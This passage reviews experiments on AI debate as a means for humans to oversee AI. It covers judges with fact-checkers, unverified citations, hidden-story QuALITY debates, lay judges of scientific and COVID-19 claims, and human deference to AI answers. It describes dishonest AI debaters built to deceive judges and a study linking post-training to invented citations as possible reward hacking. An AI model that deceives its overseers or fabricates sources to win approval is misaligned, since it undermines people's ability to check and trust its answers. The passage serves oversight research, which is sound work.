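Access to a fact-checker made both judges less accurate. The 70B judge gave 6 wrong verdicts with no questions and 30 with two. The smallest change for the 8B judge, from 59 to 68 wrong verdicts, could easily be due to chance. The perfect score with 20 questions is also weak evidence. If the true error rate were still 5.3%, about one in eight sets of 39 debates would contain no wrong verdicts.

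Marcellino looked at debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking the fact-checker any questions but wrongly after asking some, and found two main patterns. In the first, the judge asked about something true, or nearly true, that the honest debater had said, and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the group had paid but did not mention whether there was a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no". This pattern accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. In the second pattern, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge took that as a reason to believe the dishonest side. This accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors.

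A confirmed claim should count for little, because most of what a good liar says is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of an honest debater's factual claims are true, and 85% of a liar's. A judge starts out thinking that Red is equally likely to be honest or lying. If one of Red's claims proves true, the chance that Red is honest rises only to 95 ÷ (95 + 85), or about 53%. If the claim proves false, the chance that Red is lying rises to 15 ÷ (15 + 5), or 75%. A false claim is therefore far more informative, but only if the fact-checker is reliable. If the fact-checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, that 75% falls to about 62%.

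Marcellino cautions that the first pattern looks more like a flaw in the experiment than a deep problem with debate, and that the stronger judge was already less prone to the second pattern. A better fact-checker would probably have removed many of the errors, though perhaps not all. With two questions, the 70B judge made at least 24 errors that it had not made with none. If 40% of those were unrelated to faulty answers, about ten would remain even with a better fact-checker. Marcellino also thinks people may well misread a fact-check or trust someone for saying true but irrelevant things.

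It is more surprising that the 70B judge did so well with nothing to check, possibly because the dishonest debater didn't lie very boldly. Marcellino quotes a debate about whether a blockade strengthened or weakened one state's economy. The honest debater says that the state's iron output overtook its earlier bronze output and that its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater calls the first fact misleading and the loss of revenue temporary, but denies neither, so the judge can treat both as agreed. If the dishonest debater had denied them, the judge would have been closer to guessing. Marcellino lists better dishonest strategies as a question for further work.

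The check also came at a different point than in the cat-or-dog game, where the argument had already narrowed to one pixel and debaters who had seen the picture chose what to reveal. In Marcellino's experiment, the judge chose among dozens of claims without knowing which ones mattered, and the debaters could not respond to the answers. Letting the honest debater choose the claim to check might work better, but this experiment did not test that.

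### Citations that nobody checks

Outside experiments, debaters would often cite sources that the judge has no time to look up. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of such citations in single answers rather than debates. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers randomly came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links relevant to the answer, while others saw links taken from earlier participants' questions.

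Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though they trusted random links less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could hover over a link to see where it led, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Those who checked trusted the answer less, perhaps because doubtful people are more likely to check. The study didn't measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did measure that, in an experiment with 308 people, and found that showing sources made people rely less on incorrect answers. Citations can evidently help if they give people something useful to check.

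AI judges have related weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes even when told not to trust them. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested people and AI models for several biases, including deference to apparent authority, and found both vulnerable to varying degrees. Inventing an authority takes almost no effort, as shown by a prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which tests AI judges in a similar way. The prompt asks a model to invent a book with a random author, a year between 1990 and 2024, a fitting title and a page number.

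However, an invented citation does not always make a model believe the claim. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven language models true and false claims with real citations, invented ones or none. On false claims, invented citations made three models err less often and three err more often, and had no clear effect on the seventh. On true claims, invented citations raised every model's error rate, by 3 to 22 percentage points, and real citations raised it for six of the seven.

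An honest debater might therefore make a true claim less convincing by adding an unchecked reference. The study's design may exaggerate this risk, because Khurana and colleagues took half of the citations from a different field than the claim, and it is reasonable to be suspicious when someone cites a law journal for a fact about biology.

In a debate, the opponent can object that a source does not exist, but a judge who cannot look it up has to guess who is right. The problem is more serious if the judge's verdicts are used for training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available language models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of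 citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

This does not prove that rewards for citing caused the models to invent references. Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, and the models may have been obeying the request for sources. But a judge who counts references without checking them would reward the same behaviour. Automatic checking could catch invented references, but it has the same weakness as Marcellino's fact-checker. Naboulsi used an AI model to search the web for each reference, and when its searches worked badly, it failed to confirm works that exist. In a debate, such a mistake would count against an honest debater who had cited a real source.

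## Can judges find the right answer in a text they see only through quotations?

Most of the evidence on verified quotes comes from QuALITY, a set of reading questions. Its makers hired people to read whole texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and write multiple-choice questions about them. They gave five other people 45 seconds to search the text for the answer. A question counts as hard if most of the five got it wrong but readers with unlimited time got it right. Debate researchers usually keep two of the four answers, the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

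Between 2022 and 2024, several overlapping teams ran debate experiments on these questions. Samuel Bowman worked on all the experiments with human judges, so they are not fully independent. Reading both sides' arguments did not help the judges in the two earliest experiments, but debate helped in most of the later ones.

### Written arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested the simplest version of debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and added one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. For each judge who picked their answer, writers earned ten cents if the answer was right and fifty cents if it was wrong,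 because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 online workers. They could search the story for 90 seconds while they decided, so it was not really hidden from them. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had the quotations, and on others they had both the quotations and the arguments.

With the story alone, workers picked the right answer 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had selected the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding arguments to the quotations brought no further improvement, with accuracy between 68% and 72%. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading.

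One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. The writers could add further quotations. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgment.

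After the rebuttals, judges who saw quotations and arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the quotations. The remaining verdicts were wrong answers or abstentions. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. More judges abstained, and the figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7%. The difference between judges with and without arguments was not statistically significant under either payment scheme. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers graded a sample, every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer.

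These are demanding tests of debate, because someone with five minutes and the whole story may learn more by looking for the answer than by reading two arguments, one of which is meant to deceive. The comparison group also had quotations chosen by both sides, which are part of what a debate provides. The experiments therefore show that the prose around the quotations did not help judges, but they don't show that judges would have done as well with no debate at all.

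### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were on the research team. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including the 250 characters of quotation. In a pilot, debaters did not always use all of a longer limit, and a shorter one made it hard to present a coherent case.

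Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human adviser. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

In a debate the researchers chose as an illustration, the question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. The dishonest debater claimed Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation was real, and after one round the judge gave this answer a 70% probability.

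The honest debater argued that Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats. The judge began to favour this answer but asked how buying arms had led to the Cubans' arrest. The honest debater then quoted the moment when Pashkov takes an invoice he got from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The judge ended by giving the right answer a 99% probability. A different judge answered the same question after talking to a dishonest consultant, who used the line about disturbances, and chose the wrong answer.

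The evidence for debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is not very strong. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants had changed by then. After they adjusted for differences between judges, the advantage was still barely statistically significant.

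Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of each wrong verdict. Each condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts, and one verdict could have several causes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. The judge in the Pashkov debate would also have been wrong if they had stopped after one round.

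In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which was the most common problem. Michael and colleagues expect this to get worse as advisers become more skilled, while honest debaters should miss less evidence. But they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the errors alone cannot show which side would gain more.

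Judges were better at choosing the right answer than at estimating how likely they were to be right. Their average score was −0.89 in the human debates, only slightly better than the −1 they would have received under the experiment's scoring rule for declaring 50% at the start and stopping. In the human consultancies they did worse than that, averaging −1.24. The main reason for these low scores is probably overconfidence, which the scoring rule penalizes heavily. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

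The researchers also had people judge GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as both debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its 87 debates and 80% of its 76 consultancies, so there was no sign that an opponent helped. GPT-4 used quotations badly. Its two debaters together quoted about 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 for two human debaters, and about a third of their quoted text repeated earlier quotations.

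GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. They chose correctly 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant and 74% of the time when it was honest. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues think debate may become more useful as AI systems get better at deception, because an opponent has less to contribute when the judge can already spot the lies.

### Training a judge on one-turn debates

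Later in 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described a simpler experiment in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. All the participants were versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2. Two copies read the text, and each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had run into trouble because models lost track of the debate over several rounds or ignored their opponents. Debaters could quote the text as much as they liked, and software marked which quotes were real. The judge saw only the arguments.

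Radhakrishnan rewarded the debater during training according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. At the same time, he trained the judge to predict the correct answers. The table shows the results on 500 questions kept out of training.

| | Before training | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads both arguments | 73.1% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Judge who sees only the question and answers | 67.2% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

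The arguments therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points before training and nearly 11 afterwards. The judge with no arguments was trained on the same questions, so the improvement did not come only from familiarity with this kind of question. But the experiment included no comparison with a single adviser or with quotations alone, so it does not show how much the judge gained from hearing both sides.

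Radhakrishnan had also hoped the judge would become more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. He found no strong effect and suspected the models were not yet capable enough.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues did find this effect a few months later. Their main debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy, which had not seen the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive. A debate lasted three rounds. Debaters had up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so neither kind of transcript exceeded 900 words.

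In the main human experiment, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The AI judges in the table are also GPT-4-Turbo.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |

Human judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, the same gap as with Michael and colleagues' human debaters, but this time there is much stronger evidence that the gap is real. The 28-point gap between debate and no help is a rougher estimate, because the 60% score without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The AI judges did no better than guessing when they had only the question, and an AI judge with the whole story scored 92.5%. For AI judges, debate therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between having only the question and having the whole story.

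To verify a quote, the software removed punctuation and capital letters from both the quote and the story, then looked for an exact match. One wrong word left an honest quote unverified. Because the software ignored punctuation, a debater could also have turned a character's question, "He took the money?", into a statement and still had it verified.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by holding a tournament between 20 debaters. They created the debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each model wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. Each debater received an Elo rating, as chess players do. A debater rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their debates. The ratings depend only on which debater the judge picks, so calculating them doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

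Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on different questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge picked the right answer. Higher-rated debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but the gain was larger when they defended the truth. For example, if a debater's rating rises by 100 points when it is honest and by 50 when it is lying, the difference shifts by 50 points in favor of the honest copy. On these questions, the honest debater had the advantage that Irving and colleagues predicted, and that advantage grew with skill. With consultants, more persuasion made the judge less accurate.

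The researchers checked the result for debate with people, who gave 519 verdicts on the work of two weaker models. GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141, while the weaker models had ratings of 79 and −60. As expected, people judged the weaker models' debates less accurately than GPT-4-Turbo's, though the questions differed from those in the main experiment, and harder questions could explain some of the drop. People's accuracy was very similar for the two weaker models despite the 139-point difference in rating, so what persuades an AI judge is evidently only a rough guide to what persuades people.

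Calling the stronger debaters more "persuasive" is slightly misleading, because they used more and longer verified quotes and may have helped the judge by finding better evidence rather than by arguing better. Selecting the best of 16 drafts also optimizes less strongly for winning than training a model to win would. Training might produce tricks that never appear among 16 drafts.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael pointed out a problem with the contrast between debate and consultancy in Khan and colleagues' study. Their AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, so its low score in consultancy is partly due to gullibility. He added that accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill in later work led by Samuel Arnesen, which used a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained to win.

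Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, rather than the judges, were limiting accuracy, because poor quotations by the honest debater had contributed to about two thirds of the wrong verdicts after debates. This is plausible, but they looked for causes only in the wrong verdicts, and honest debaters may also have quoted poorly in many debates that they won. In the debates without judge questions, several people read the same transcript, so one poorly chosen quotation could produce several of the errors.

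### Why did the results differ?

The experiments differed both in what they gave the judge and in what they compared debate with.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with both sides' arguments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with quotations only |
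| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations | 78% | 80% with a consultant |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, AI judge | Quotations | 78% | 67% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations | 88% | 78% with a consultant |

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues did not. In their own study, debates could always go on for another round, judges could ask questions, and judges could not read the story. They did not test any of these separately.

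Khan and colleagues later ran debates of up to six rounds with AI judges. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse after that. People may be different, and 7 of the 16 human judges who gave feedback would have found more than three rounds useful. Debates with a fixed number of rounds don't fully test Michael and colleagues' argument that debaters lie less when the judge can always ask for another reply. Khan and colleagues also found the same accuracy in debates with and without questions from human judges.

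None of these experiments varied the judges' access to the story while keeping the debates the same. Radhakrishnan's results fit the idea that access matters, because his AI judge benefited from a single round of arguments when the text was hidden. But his judges, debaters and comparison differed from those of Parrish and colleagues, so this is only indirect support.

The evidence for debater skill is better, since Khan and colleagues varied it deliberately. Michael and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, as their judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 78% with GPT-4, although that difference could be due to chance. But skill can't explain everything. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without selecting the best of several drafts. Human judges were right in at least 86% of those debates, and they were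 more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The two studies also differed in their instructions to the model, their judges and their questions, and nobody has established which of these differences mattered.

Ambiguous questions may be part of the explanation. Parrish and colleagues noticed that some of their questions were matters of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers were defensible. Debaters in about 13% of Michael and colleagues' debates later rated the official answer as disputable or worse. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all the readers without a time limit had called answerable and unambiguous. This probably raised their judges' accuracy but would not by itself explain why debate beat consultancy.

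Some experiments tested the effect of quotations directly, and their results agree more than the studies' main findings suggest. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, quotations helped people but arguments did not, and Khan and colleagues' AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone. Much of the benefit of debate on these questions therefore probably comes from having two opponents search the text for evidence, and less from what they say about it. None of these studies tested this by showing people only the two sides' quotations and hiding the story.

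### Does a hidden text stand in for expertise?

An obvious objection to all the experiments with a hidden story is that the judge could have answered most of the questions by reading it. Such a judge lacks only access to the evidence, and can understand the decisive sentence once the honest debater quotes it. In a dispute between experts, however, the judge may see the decisive step and still not understand it. The judge of the quantum debate, for example, could not work out whether a measurement would repair Red's calculation.

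Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both list this as a limitation. Carro and colleagues instead chose debaters that were more capable than their judges overall. They argue that a gap in overall capability includes differences that privileged access to information does not, such as differences in persuasive skill.

Stories are also unusually easy to quote. Michael and colleagues' debaters could settle a question by revealing a few per cent of the text. An expert's knowledge may instead come from thousands of examples, as a doctor's intuition or a native speaker's sense of grammar does, and there may be no passage that proves it. An AI system may likewise have learned things in training that it cannot trace to any source.

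The experimenters defend hiding the text partly on practical grounds. They repeatedly need judges who don't know the answer and debaters who do, and each new story provides both, as long as nobody judges two questions about the same story. With real subjects, judges learn as they go, and it is hard to keep finding questions they know nothing about. Michael and colleagues also consider a hidden text a reasonable way to imitate the judge's position when AI systems know far more than the judge. Radhakrishnan thought gaps in ability would eventually be more relevant, but that gaps in information might work in similar ways and were easier to study with the models of 2023.

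Khan and colleagues also used a hidden text because their attempts without one had failed. On all but one of ten sets of questions, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered the questions directly. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help Claude 2, a weaker model, either, and the researchers suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough. The debaters also often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer in subjects such as mathematics. A story offers more material for a plausible lie, so a debater assigned the wrong answer defends it better.

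This explains why they chose stories, but it also limits what the result means, because they found that debate worked in a setting they had adopted after it failed in others. They recommended trying debate again with stronger models and harder questions.

Researchers continued to hide the stories from judges after that. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes debates on QuALITY in which the judge sees only the transcript. The stated reason is that this forces the judge to decide based on the quality of the arguments and makes the outcome depend more on reasoning skill. That is only partly true if judges rely mostly on quotations, because a debater can also win by finding the right passage, and a judge can choose correctly by recognizing it, without either reasoning especially well.

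## Can lay people judge scientific disputes when no text is hidden from them?

In a scientific dispute, the judge usually lacks background knowledge rather than access to a hidden document. Two studies had a total of several hundred lay people judge AI debates about science. Judges reached the right answer 58% of the time in one study and 70% in the other, compared with 78% to 88% when people judged multi-round debates about stories hidden from them.

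### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims, ten on each of ten topics such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false claim is that the country funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flights and gave up because the flights were not viable.

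Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two claims in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each copy also had to defend a broader position behind its claim, so the dishonest debater on supersonic flight had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The honest debater described Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The dishonest one argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges were told not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only compare two confident accounts.

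Each judge first chose between the two broader positions, then between the two specific claims. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with correct and incorrect broad beliefs, to see whether debate led people away from correct answers as well as toward them.

In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) chose the true claim before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Another 80 people questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for one of the claims. Of these, 41 (51.3%) were right before the questioning and 39 (48.8%) were right afterwards.

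Judges who began with the wrong broad belief gained most from the debates. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which was still below half.

### Is debate better than a single adviser?

These results do not show that debate works better than consultancy. One group made a significant gain and the other made none, but the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges in the main text or the appendices.

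After the debate, 57.6% of judges were right, compared with 48.8% after the consultancy. By a rough calculation from the published figures, groups of this size would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

Comparing the changes favours debate more, since its judges gained 16 points while the consultancy judges lost between two and three. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the debate group started ten points lower. Among people with the wrong broad belief, 20% of the debate group and 37.5% of the consultancy group chose the true claim before reading any arguments. People who guess again will be right half the time on average, so a group that starts below 50% by bad luck will tend to improve whatever it reads. This can't explain the whole gain, because the debate group finished above 50%.

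Two other groups in the study read debates in the same way before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Across all three groups, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Debate therefore probably helps people with such questions, but by about ten percentage points rather than sixteen. With the three groups combined, the difference in gains between debate and consultancy would arise by chance about one time in ten.

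Besides the presence of an opponent, the two conditions differed in format and pay. Consultancy judges questioned their adviser, while debate judges read a finished transcript. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, which may have affected how carefully people worked.

### Confidence, related questions and groups

Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the main debate condition. Confidence after a debate was somewhat informative, since judges whose confidence was at least 85 were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a supervisor who kept only these would have to settle the remaining questions another way.

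Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. After reading about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Of 89 judges, 50.6% were right about the first question before the debate and 58.4% were right about the new question after it. The researchers take the similarity to their main result as a sign that the benefit carried over. This is weak evidence, because 58.4% is not clearly better than guessing in a group of this size. Also, nobody answered the new questions without reading a debate first, so the new questions may just have been easier.

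Discussing the debate barely changed people's accuracy. In the group of 127, people met in small online groups for three to ten minutes to discuss what they had read. Their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. In the group of 105, each person exchanged arguments with two AI models, one assigned to each claim. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which means three more people judged correctly.

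The best result came from voting. The researchers put 216 judges into groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and scored each group's majority answer. Accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The members of these groups never met, and much of the groups' advantage follows from arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 58.6%, the average after a debate, the majority is right 62.8% of the time. When p is below 50%, the majority is less accurate than its members. Voting therefore exaggerates the gain from any debate that raises judges' accuracy from just under 50% to just over 50%. Weighting votes by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct.

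### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. It recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

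The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each. The debaters could cite sources that the researchers had collected through web searches, including both reliable articles and misinformation. As in a hidden-text experiment, judges could not open the sources, but here they had no verified quotes, so they had to rely on what the debaters said the sources contained.

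The table shows how often judges were right in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges did ten points better after debates than after consultancies, and here the direct comparison is statistically significant. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics, and only the first is significant on its own. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the advantage differed between the groups, but the result was inconclusive, so it does not show that debate helps mainstream judges more.

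The study's design may have inflated debate's advantage over consultancy. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore already had practice at the task. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, which suggests that they were not much better informed, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

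### What an opponent prevents

The percentages in both studies can be converted back into numbers of people who changed their minds. The table covers only mainstream judges for the COVID-19 claims.

| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar technology, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Unfamiliar technology, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
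| COVID-19, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |

Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did. Its advantage came almost entirely from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant disagreed with them. Sceptical judges in the same position kept theirs 61% of the time, and the way they changed their answers did not differ clearly between debate and consultancy.

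The same figures help explain why debate raised accuracy by 16 points in the main experiment by Carro and colleagues but by only 7 in the COVID-19 study. A group that starts at 41% accuracy has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose than a group that starts at 63%. If judges who started at 63.2% corrected 35% of their errors and lost 11% of their right answers, they would finish at about 70%, almost exactly where the COVID-19 judges did. With the rates from all three groups that read debates about technology, they would finish at about 66%. Starting accuracy could therefore account for most of the difference, though the studies also used different models and only one allowed citations and questions.

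The starting points differed partly because the researchers chose their claims differently. Carro and colleagues wrote each false claim to follow from a broad false belief, and people who held that belief mostly accepted the claim. Many of the COVID-19 claims have little to do with whether someone trusts vaccines, and sceptics judged the claims almost as accurately as everyone else before the debates. The COVID-19 results are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem about whether debate can change the mind of someone whose convictions favour the wrong answer.

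### When deferring to the AI looks like oversight

In both studies, the single adviser, or consultant, was wrong about half the time. Judges of the COVID-19 claims were right in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with an incorrect one. At those rates, they would have been more accurate with a consultant than with debate if the consultant had been right more than about 70% of the time.

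Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman, in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. The people using the model appeared to be questioning it and catching its mistakes.

On exam questions testing factual knowledge, longer conversations with the model were associated with worse answers. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

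A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone, even if the person catches none of the model's errors on unfamiliar questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, the person gets about 55 right. A model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question gets 70. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 42 = 82, but the person accepts all 18 of the model's errors on those 60. If the model improves to 95%, the pair gets 97, and the person still catches none of the model's errors on those questions.

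The message counts do not prove that people did this, since hard questions could produce both longer conversations and more errors. The pattern also did not appear in the experiment's questions about long stories. Participants had only five minutes, which was too short to read the whole story, so they would rarely have known the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with advisers who were usually right. In a pilot, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time alone. People who chatted with it scored 69%, and those who also read a one-turn debate between AI-written arguments scored 73%. Neither group did better than it would have by copying the model's answer every time.

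In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions about surgery, law and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. They scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, about the same as the answers they were checking.

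Research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. One participant wrote that nothing they found had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so they had to conclude it was correct. A layperson who searches for twenty minutes may well miss contrary evidence that an opposing debater might have found, and a judge who does not know which side the AI favours cannot simply defer to it. But Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with replies. They also knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than a leading model that simply gave them the answer it believed.

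### Paying experts to lie

People have long had to choose between experts who disagree, for example on juries. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether two opposed experts help people choose correctly. The experiment used 324 students and mathematics problems from a college entrance exam. Each problem had two possible answers, and students had a minute to choose one. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

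Before each problem, the experimenters picked two students at random to be the experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who didn't. The other expert's payments were reversed. The listeners knew about this arrangement but not which expert had which payments.

When the experts could only announce an answer, listeners did not do clearly better overall than students working alone. They did better only when both experts truthfully gave the same answer, which listeners took as a sign that it was right. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari likewise found that adding a second informed sender, whose interests conflicted with the first's, did not improve decisions, even though misreporting carried a cost.

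Boudreau and McCubbins then fined experts $15, $5 or $1 for lying. All three fines made the experts more truthful and the listeners more accurate. Truthfulness did not differ significantly between the three amounts, although an expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading eleven listeners. In other sessions, the experimenters checked the experts' answers, always or half the time, and replaced false ones before the listeners heard them. Checking alone did not make the experts significantly more truthful, but it helped the listeners, who heard fewer lies. The experts told the truth more often when being caught in a lie also meant paying a dollar or two.

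Fines and checks work here because the experimenters know the answer to every problem. In AI oversight, a partial check could still be useful if it covered enough claims and if being caught carried a heavy penalty. The threat would have to change what the debaters say, because it may do little by itself to convince the judge. Many experiments in Nyhan (2010), *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, tested whether people believe a statement more when they learn that someone made it in testimony to a court or to Congress, and learning this rarely made a significant difference.

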